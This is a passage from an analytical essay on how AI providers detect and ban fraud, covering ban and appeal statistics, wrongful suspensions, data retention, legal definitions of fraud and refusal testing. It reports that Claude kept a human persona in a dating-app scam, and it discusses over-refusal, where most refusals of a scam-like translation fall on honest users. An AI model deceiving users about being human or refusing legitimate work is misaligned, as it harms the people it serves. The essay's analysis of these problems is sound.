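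| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain the change, but it may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or let more people clear themselves by proving their identity.

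The reversals in early 2026 equal only 0.4% of the bans, but this doesn't measure the error rate, because most banned users never appealed and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some who did. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the reversals account for about 42,000 mistaken bans. If unappealed bans were also mistaken at the rate at which Anthropic reversed appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million.

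The higher figure is probably much too high, because a reseller with thousands of automatically created accounts has little reason to appeal. Those accounts also increase the total number of bans, which makes the 0.4% look reassuring. Neither figure is an error rate for fraud, because the totals cover every kind of ban.

OpenAI publishes less. *Trust & transparency* counts government requests and child-safety reports but gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals. OpenAI's EU figures are hard to interpret as counts of bans because, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, they cover only users in the EU, count warnings as suspensions, and can include several actions against one piece of content.

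Online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. That is almost three times Anthropic's latest reversal rate, but the EU figure covers deleted and hidden posts as well as suspended accounts. A low reversal rate can also mean that a company rarely admits mistakes.

Outside review would help settle this, but reviewers need evidence that companies may not hand over. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needs to check the decision. A fraud ban by an AI provider could be even harder to review, because the evidence may include months of private conversations and a confidential tip.

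### Known mistakes

On April 18, 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, a Latin American company that offers international transfers and prepaid cards. It restored them more than 15 hours after a complaint by Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, went viral, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Anthropic apologised, and Molina said the ban appeared to be a false positive.

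Anthropic told Belo that its software had detected "a high volume of signals" of violations and that staff had then reviewed them. Anthropic did not name the signals in the notice, which is quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. Nothing published shows that Anthropic suspected Belo of fraud, though a fraud classifier might flag a company that regularly writes about transfers and cards.

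The case shows that human reviewers can miss a mistake. It also shows the risk of acting against a whole group of accounts, since one wrong decision stopped more than 60 people from using Claude.

OpenAI's clearest mistakes in 2026 were a technical fault and a user's wrongful ban:

- On June 5 it "incorrectly suspended" some accounts and restored access the same day, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log. rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complained that users were still having appeals refused after a fault the previous week. OpenAI's support staff confirmed the fault and asked affected users to contact them.
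- Later that month, a user quoted an email in which OpenAI admitted wrongly deactivating an account and apologised. In the same forum thread, *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a user suspected a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection, but had only the timing to go on.

Complaints from November are less certain. IT之家's *曝 ChatGPT 突现封号风波，200 美元 Pro 用户也遭殃* describes a subscriber who lost an account because OpenAI had linked it to another, closed account. The subscriber denied ever owning or using a second account, and OpenAI rejected the appeal after about an hour. If the denial is true, the ban was a mistake caused by linking accounts, but a scammer would presumably deny it too.

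### Who is most exposed

Translators' requests resemble those of scammers, and a translation agency's staff may also share a payment card and a network address. Fraud researchers may produce even more suspicious material. Gressel and colleagues had a language model write hundreds of scam conversations to test filters, and a provider that saw only those requests might think they came from a scam operation.

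People on shared or changing networks can trigger different alarms. *Власники платних підписок ChatGPT втрачають доступ до акаунтів* (Мінфін, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats logins from unusual places, unknown devices and many simultaneous sessions as signs of suspicious activity. A travelling consultant with a phone, a laptop and a VPN could show all three. Some users blamed VPNs for their November bans, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A blocked network address is a much smaller problem than a banned account, because the user can switch to another network.

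Honest people in places known for scams can lose their accounts even if a provider calculates the probability of fraud correctly. In the earlier invented example, six weak signals gave a 7% probability of fraud when one account in 10,000 was fraudulent. If one in 100 were fraudulent in a particular city, the same signals would give 88%. An honest translator there could be banned for habits that would attract little attention in another city. Providers could reduce this unfairness by using location to choose which accounts to review, then requiring evidence about the user's own activity before a ban.

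The harm a ban causes depends partly on whether users can still retrieve their data. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that people on its consumer plans can still log in to export their data after a ban for misuse. Several ChatGPT users in the November complaints said they had lost access to years of notes or work.

### The privacy cost

A provider can compare six weeks of translations only if it has kept them. OpenAI removes API requests and replies from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, so an investigator who relied on those logs could miss the beginning of a two-month romance scam.

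Any data a provider keeps can also reach people outside the company. OpenAI received 75 government requests for users' content in the second half of 2025, and disclosed data in response to 62. It received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. These numbers are small for a service the size of ChatGPT, but keeping data longer would expose more of it to each request.

Some business customers have the no-storage contracts mentioned earlier, known as zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes checking these customers' messages one at a time. Such checks might catch a forged police notice, but they could not compare thirty wrong-number openers from the same customer.

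Both companies changed their approach in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required conversations with its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage and data extortion, become visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in certain cases, such as after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

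This rule would do little against most scams, because scammers don't need the most capable models. The dating-app studio used weaker versions of Claude, which the rule does not cover.

After customers objected, Anthropic announced a compromise in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention. Other organisations still have to accept 30 days of retention, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

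OpenAI's version is Private Safety Processing, which it was testing in August and now includes in its developer documentation. Customers keep control of their data and OpenAI receives only a narrow warning signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

The two systems differ in who receives the warning. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This could work well for a bank with one dishonest employee, but it would be useless if the customer were the fraudster. The dating-app studio, for example, would have received the alerts about its own apps.

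Anthropic can try to keep such customers out by limiting who is eligible for zero-retention access, but people it means to exclude can still get that access indirectly. The banned biology platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners after the ban.

### Should providers monitor more?

The best argument for wider monitoring is that scammers' targets have no say in the provider's privacy settings. A longer history can also help show that some users are honest, such as victims checking a scammer's messages.

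However, almost everyone whose conversations a provider stored and searched would be innocent, and people discuss illnesses, debts and divorces with these models. The benefit is also unknown, because no provider has published how many more scams it found by keeping conversations longer. Scammers who feel watched can move to another company's model or run one on their own computers.

A search prompted by specific evidence seems easier to justify than constant analysis of every account. If someone reports a fake law firm, investigators can limit their reading to the conversations that name it. But this method misses any scam that nobody has reported. A provider that wants to monitor more widely could publish the results of a trial, showing how many scams the extra monitoring found and how many honest accounts it flagged.

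### When the scammer is also a victim

Some people typing for scam centres are there against their will, as the staff records from Poipet suggested. A provider can still ban their accounts, because it has to protect the targets whether or not the workers had a choice. But managers who fine staff for missed quotas might also blame them for a lost account, and the workers could lose a place to ask about escape or legal help.

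Referrals to the police need more care than bans because an account's login records may lead to the worker typing the messages rather than the manager who keeps the money. Police will see that worker only as a suspect unless they receive the records of debts, fines and detention along with the scam messages, which would give them reason to ask whether the worker needs rescuing.

OpenAI has not said which authorities received its Poipet indicators or whether those indicators included the signs of trafficking. A provider could also list anti-trafficking helplines in its ban notices, although a manager who shares or monitors the account might read the notice first.

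## Can fraud be defined by patterns of use?

Police and prosecutors judge a scam worker by criminal law, which defines fraud without mentioning patterns of use. Providers write their own rules and could include such patterns in their definition.

### Fraud in law

Under the UK's *Fraud Act 2006*, a person can commit fraud by dishonestly making a false representation to make a gain or cause someone a loss. The gain or loss must be in money or other property. A misleading statement counts as false if the person making it knows that it is, or might be, misleading. The main offences apply in England, Wales and Northern Ireland but not in Scotland.

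Courts decide whether a defendant was dishonest by asking first what the defendant knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. A scammer who thinks it is fair to cheat rich foreigners therefore cannot use that belief as a defence.

US federal law has a similar offence called wire fraud. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, sets out four elements:

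1. The defendant knowingly devised or joined a scheme to get money or property through false statements or promises.
2. The false statements were material, meaning that they could influence someone to part with money or property.
3. The defendant intended to deceive and cheat.
4. The defendant used an electronic communication across state or national borders for an essential part of the scheme.

Neither law requires a minimum number of messages or victims. In its guidance for prosecutors, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Fraud Act 2006*, the service even suggests that a letter found in a suspect's home may be enough if he meant to send it. (Elsewhere in the guidance, it tells prosecutors that they need evidence of communication.)

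Fraud does not require anyone to lose money either. OpenAI could not confirm any losses in the Poipet case, but the scammers' work could still be fraud. The lack of a confirmed loss does remove some useful evidence, though. The Crown Prosecution Service points out that a gain or loss often helps to prove dishonesty.

The table applies these elements to the wrong-number message, supposing that its sender claims to be a nurse called Emma.

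| Element | What a provider would need to know | Where it might find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | Whether Emma exists | Off-platform checks, or an earlier request to invent her |
| Knowledge and dishonesty | What the user knows and what the target believes | Account history |
| Materiality (US only) | Whether the lie could influence a payment | Account history, especially replies pasted in from the target |
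| Intent to gain or cause loss | What the friendly chat is leading to | Account history, or a linked account that handles the payments |
| Communication | Whether anyone sent the message | Off-platform evidence |

A single exchange seldom settles any of these points, though some reveal intent, such as a request to calculate how much to take from a victim before blocking him.

Account metadata can help show who made a statement, but rarely whether it was false. Paying with a stolen card is an exception, because it falsely implies permission to use the card, but it deceives the provider or the bank, not the man in Jakarta.

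### What providers prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban any use for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which has a longer list, users must not "Undertake, facilitate, or generate content for fraudulent activities, schemes, scams" and related abuses. None of the three policies defines fraud.

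Some of AI developers' rules ban a kind of model output, while others ban a kind of user conduct.

| Provider | What the rule bans | Output or conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Use for fraud or scams | Conduct |
| Google | Frauds, scams and other deceptive actions | Conduct |
| Google | Generating or distributing content that facilitates phishing | Both |
| Anthropic | Undertaking or facilitating scams | Conduct |
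| Anthropic | Generating content for scams | Output, judged by its purpose |
| Anthropic | Creating fake IDs, licences or employment records | Output |
| Anthropic | Coordinating malicious activity across accounts to avoid detection | Conduct |

The wording of developers' fraud rules used to focus more on output. Anthropic once put its fraud rules under the heading "Abusive or fraudulent content", and now puts them under a heading about fraudulent practices. Google formerly banned "Generating content for deceptive or fraudulent activities", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Where Google Doesn't Let You Use Its Generative AI Features*.

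The change in wording is weak evidence that detection changed. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite introduced no new policies and did not alter enforcement. It also kept the older wording in its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of medical models.

Even a ban on generating content for scams depends on the user's purpose. It covers a fake FBI letter that the user plans to send to a victim, but not one written for a novel. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* makes a similar distinction when it describes enforcement. Its example of a privacy violation is attempting to generate certain content, while its example of fraud is using generated content to deceive people.

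Providers can also act on much less evidence than a criminal conviction requires. A US jury must find each element of wire fraud proved beyond reasonable doubt. Anthropic can suspend users it suspects of breaking its policy, and OpenAI can withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. A provider could therefore use the legal definition of fraud with a lower standard of proof.

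### The precedent from social media

Facebook had to choose between judging content and judging conduct several years earlier, when it was trying to stop covert political campaigns. Gleicher (2019), then its head of cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most posts in such campaigns were not provably false and would have been acceptable political speech if real supporters had written them.

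Facebook therefore looked for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which several accounts or pages cooperate to deceive others about their identity and activities. Gleicher said the company had removed more than 50 networks in a year for their behaviour rather than their identity or words. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, Facebook also considered content an unreliable signal because deceptive campaigns reuse real people's posts and real people unknowingly share the campaigns' memes.

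Camille François, then at the research company Graphika, proposed a broader framework the same year. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, divided online deception into three parts:

- **Manipulative actors** knowingly run covert campaigns and hide who they are.
- **Deceptive behaviours** are techniques, such as automated accounts or paid engagement, that let a few people look like many.
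- **Harmful content** is the material itself, such as false medical advice or a doctored photograph.

One campaign can involve all three. Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019 and said it did so because of their behaviour, not their content. François notes that later analysis found hate speech and manipulated images of politicians in the material.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report presents one of its main findings under the heading "Actor, behavior, content." Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, so OpenAI concluded that AI-generated text was not the deciding factor. The popularity of the accounts that posted the text probably mattered more. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* proposes distribution as a fourth part of François's scheme, and OpenAI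 likewise calls the distribution network an essential component of scams. But distribution is also one of the parts of a scam that AI providers are least able to observe.

OpenAI borrowed the word "behaviour" from François but uses it differently. François was mainly describing amplification techniques, which Facebook can often see in how accounts act. In OpenAI's scam cases, such as Poipet, the "Behavior" section relies mostly on the text of conversations. In the Date Bait case, OpenAI puts the daily reports on victims under a separate heading, "Completions" (what the model produced), although they are some of the best evidence of how the group behaved.

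Facebook's problem also differs from OpenAI's in a more basic way. Creating 200 fake accounts to praise a mayor breaks Facebook's rules even if the praise is sincere, but the number alone doesn't make it wrong to translate 200 friendly greetings.

Facebook's approach also required judging purpose. The current rule, Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies regardless of content or ideology, but only to networks that aim to deceive people or evade enforcement. Honest campaigns also coordinate. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, called organising supporters' social media posts a routine campaign practice.

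In an article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that coordination and authenticity are matters of degree and that deciding where they begin involves value judgements. Facebook acknowledged part of this problem in its *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (Gleicher, 2020), which described grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

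### Three possible definitions

A provider could define fraudulent use in at least three ways.

- **By output.** A use is fraudulent if the user asks the model for something on a fixed list, such as a forged licence or a message impersonating the police. The user's identity and plans do not matter.
- **By pattern of use.** A use is fraudulent if activity on one account, or on several linked accounts, meets fixed conditions within a set period. For example, the user might translate both sides of chats with ten strangers in 30 days and ask three of them for deposits. The user's reasons do not matter. A provider would need other patterns for phishing, fake job applications and so on.
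- **By purpose, with patterns as evidence.** A use is fraudulent if the user wants the model's help to deceive someone about something that matters to that person's decision, in order to obtain money or property or cause a loss. Outputs, patterns and outside information are all possible evidence of this purpose, but no particular kind is required.

The table applies the definitions to five invented cases.

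| Case | By output | By pattern of use | By purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelist writing one scam scene | Wrongly flagged | Cleared | Cleared |
| Lone scammer sending one wrong-number message | Missed | Missed | Fraud, but hard to prove |
| Bank sending its staff fake phishing emails | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Cleared |
| Companion app that hides its bots | Missed | Probably flagged, along with some honest apps | Fraud, if the lie helps sell the service |
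| Honest job seeker automating applications | Cleared | Possibly flagged | Cleared |

**The novelist** asks for a convincing letter from a fake FBI agent, which is on the list of banned outputs. The provider could add an exception for fiction. Google, for instance, says it may make exceptions for artistic or educational reasons. But an exception for fiction makes the definition depend on purpose again, and a scammer can also claim to be writing a novel.

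A scammer working alone has a good chance of escaping notice. One translated greeting is neither a suspicious output nor a pattern, but it is part of a fraud if the scammer plans to ask the recipient for money. A provider would probably need a tip to find that out.

British law comes closest to an output definition in its offences of possessing, making or supplying "articles" for use in fraud, which can include electronic files. The Home Office's *Fraud Act 2006*, a set of notes explaining the Act, gives the example of draft letters for advance-fee frauds, in which victims pay now for a promised reward later. But prosecutors still have to prove what the person knew or intended. Someone who makes credit card readers, which shops use honestly every day, commits no offence unless he intends someone to use them dishonestly. A translated greeting also has everyday honest uses, which makes it much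 more like a card reader than a forged credit card.

A bank wants to teach its employees to recognise phishing. Every month it asks a model for hundreds of emails that imitate messages from delivery companies and the tax office, sends them to staff, and records who clicks. Both the emails and the pattern of use match those of a phishing operation.

The bank also deceives its employees temporarily. But it doesn't try to take their money, and the Ninth Circuit now requires an intent to deceive *and* cheat. The court had previously approved instructions that said "deceive *or* cheat". A provider's general rule against deception, such as OpenAI's ban on "deceit", could cover this training if read literally. The provider could clear the bank by using off-platform evidence to check that all the recipients have the bank's own email addresses.

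The companion app sells messages from affectionate characters and lets customers believe the characters are human. An honest service could use the same instructions and produce the same messages. A rule based on outputs therefore misses the deception, and a rule based on patterns of use may flag both services.

The app's owner might argue that customers got plenty of enjoyable conversation for their money. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Kousisis v. United States* in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025), a contractor won painting jobs by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The contractor did the painting satisfactorily and its customer lost no money overall, but the Court unanimously upheld the fraud convictions.

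The app's lie would still have to be material. In the Ninth Circuit, a lie told to win a customer must also concern the nature of the bargain, such as price, quality or another essential aspect. Whether a match is human seems essential to someone paying to find a partner, but it may matter less to someone who only wants to practise flirting.

The dating network Anthropic banned advertised its characters as human. An app that doesn't say whether its characters are human is harder to judge. In the Ninth Circuit, leaving out a fact is fraud only if a relationship of trust creates a duty to disclose it, but a misleading half-truth can count as a false statement. A profile that gives a character a photograph, an age and a nursing job may well do more than leave out a fact.

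A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring disclosure. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to tell people they are talking to AI, either at the start of each session or in the product itself. California's bot law, quoted by François, bans bots that deceive people to sell them something, but exempts anyone who clearly discloses the bot. Under a disclosure rule, a provider only has to check what the app tells its customers, without first deciding whether the app is a fraud.

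A rule that only counted résumés could flag an honest user, such as a job seeker who writes a script to produce hundreds of truthful applications.

A harder case is a job seeker who invents a degree but would do the job well. In *Kousisis*, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave the example of a babysitter who lies about her criminal record, takes excellent care of the children and collects her pay. He worried that the Court's reasoning would make her a federal criminal. The majority relied on materiality to exclude everyday lies, but did not decide how strict that test should be.

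Defining fraud by purpose leaves the same uncertainty about borderline cases. The Crown Prosecution Service warns that not every exaggerated advertisement should lead to a conviction, and a provider would need a similar limit for exaggerated résumés. Anthropic separately bans misrepresenting professional credentials, which leaves it less to decide.

### Evidence of fraud, or fraud itself?

The definition based on purpose works best in these cases partly because everyone's intentions are given. A provider has to infer intentions from conversations, account data and whatever it can learn elsewhere.

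A supporter of pattern rules could argue that defining fraud by purpose is useless in practice if investigators always infer purpose from patterns. The provider might as well define fraud by those patterns, publish them and apply them equally to everyone. Reviewers could then count messages and deposits without guessing at anyone's motives.

Courts also infer intent from conduct. The Ninth Circuit tells jurors that they may consider a defendant's words together with the circumstances as a whole. The Crown Prosecution Service expects that an article's possible uses will often be enough to show what its owner intended, as with a device for capturing card details at a cash machine.

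An account can match a fraud pattern for innocent reasons. Suppose a translator works for a real dating agency that takes deposits for group holidays, and her account matches the pattern for a romance scam. If fraud depends on purpose, she can appeal a ban by showing her contract and the agency's bookings, but these documents don't help her if matching the pattern is itself the violation.

The choice of definition also affects when a provider can act against scammers who don't match any pattern. For example, WhatsApp might send a provider screenshots showing that a user has cheated one person out of $50,000. The provider could act on the screenshots under the purpose definition, but under the example pattern it would have to wait until the user had asked three people for deposits.

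That delay is a general weakness of pattern rules. A threshold of three requests lets the scammer ask at least three people for money before the rule applies. With a threshold of one, the provider would act sooner but would also flag landlords, wedding venues and the translator's dating agency. Small-scale scammers may never reach the threshold, and larger ones can stay below it by dividing their victims among several accounts.

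Users also need to know what a rule forbids. If the provider publishes the example pattern, a scammer can ask for two deposits on each account before switching to another. If it keeps the pattern secret, the translator can't tell that she could lose her account by accepting one more client. François identified the same conflict on social networks, where good-faith users who had broken a rule by mistake and bad-faith users trying to learn which signs gave them away would both want to know what triggered enforcement.

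A rule against cheating people out of money is easier to understand in advance than one based on patterns of use, and publishing it doesn't help anyone evade it. It is vague about exaggerated résumés, but most scammers clearly break it.

Rules based on patterns of use work better for protecting the provider's own service. Anthropic prohibits people from automating account creation and from opening a new account to get round a ban. In both cases, as with Facebook's fake accounts, the conduct itself is the violation, and users can know whether they are doing it.

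Fraud is better defined by the user's purpose than by patterns of use. Patterns can give developers a reason to investigate and serve as evidence. A strong enough pattern could justify a ban by itself, as long as the user had a chance to respond.

### What a model can learn to refuse

A model usually has only the current conversation as evidence when it decides whether to help, so it knows less about the user's purpose than an investigator does. Suppose 1,000 people each start a new conversation and ask a model to translate the same wrong-number message, and 250 of them are scammers.

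| Share of requests refused | Scammers refused | Honest users refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25 | 75 |
| 50% | 125 | 375 |
| 100% | 250 | 750 |

Training can change how often the model refuses, but three of every four refusals will still be to honest users, because their requests contain nothing that distinguishes them from fraudsters.

The model could translate the message and add that scammers often begin conversations this way. This would be useful to the man in Jakarta and only slightly annoying to a professional translator, but it would not stop the scammer.

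Training can do more to prevent fraud when a request contains better evidence of it. A model can learn to refuse requests to forge a bar association card or to press a woman for a deposit before she can speak to her son. It can also learn to answer truthfully when a user sincerely asks whether it is human, whatever the system prompt says. In the dating-app case, Claude stayed in persona in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled.

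Anthropic drew the related conclusion from its biology cases that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical work, and so cannot block harmful uses while allowing helpful ones. It recommended giving the most sensitive capabilities only to trusted users, based on evidence about their accounts and institutions.

A similar programme might suit companies that write phishing emails for staff training, because there are few of them and they can prove who they are. It would be impractical for everyday translation, which millions of people need at short notice.

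A refusal is also a poor basis for a ban. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. The novelist could trigger a block with one letter, and the companion app might exchange millions of messages without triggering any.

A model acting as an agent may have more evidence of fraud. An agent that sends the wrong-number message to 1,000 phones, reads the replies and sets up a payment page carries out the whole scam in one task. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibits using the agent to defraud or mislead others, and Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy* bans fraudulent financial transactions and "coordinated inauthentic behavior". A model could apply such rules more easily during a long task than in a single translation, unless the scammer gave each step to a different agent.

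### Tests that score one reply

Developers often test refusals by giving a model a list of requests labelled harmful or harmless and scoring each reply. This works reasonably well for a forged police notice, but not for the wrong-number message, where the correct label depends on who is asking.

If the test contains the message twice, once with each label, a model that always responds the same way will get one right and one wrong. If the message appears only as a harmful request, a model can get full marks by refusing every translator. If the developers leave the message out, the test doesn't cover the kind of help that scammers most often want.

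A high score therefore shows mainly that the model refuses openly fraudulent requests. Adding more single replies from a companion app to the test would not fix this, because if each affectionate message passes as harmless role-play, a thousand of them will pass too, and the average score will be high.

A better test would present the whole history of an account in order and record when the system intervened. Suppose a scam account contains 40 exchanges and the scammer first asks for a deposit in the 25th. An alarm at the 30th exchange identifies the scam only after the scammer has asked for money, so an alarm at the 10th looks much better.

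The test would also need honest accounts that start the same way. If a translator's first 24 exchanges are identical to the scammer's, a system that reads only the conversations cannot tell the two apart until the 25th, when the scammer asks for money and the translator does not. If it flags the scammer at the 10th exchange, it will also flag the translator. To catch the scammer sooner without flagging the translator, the provider would need evidence from outside the conversations, such as a linked account or a report from someone who received the message.
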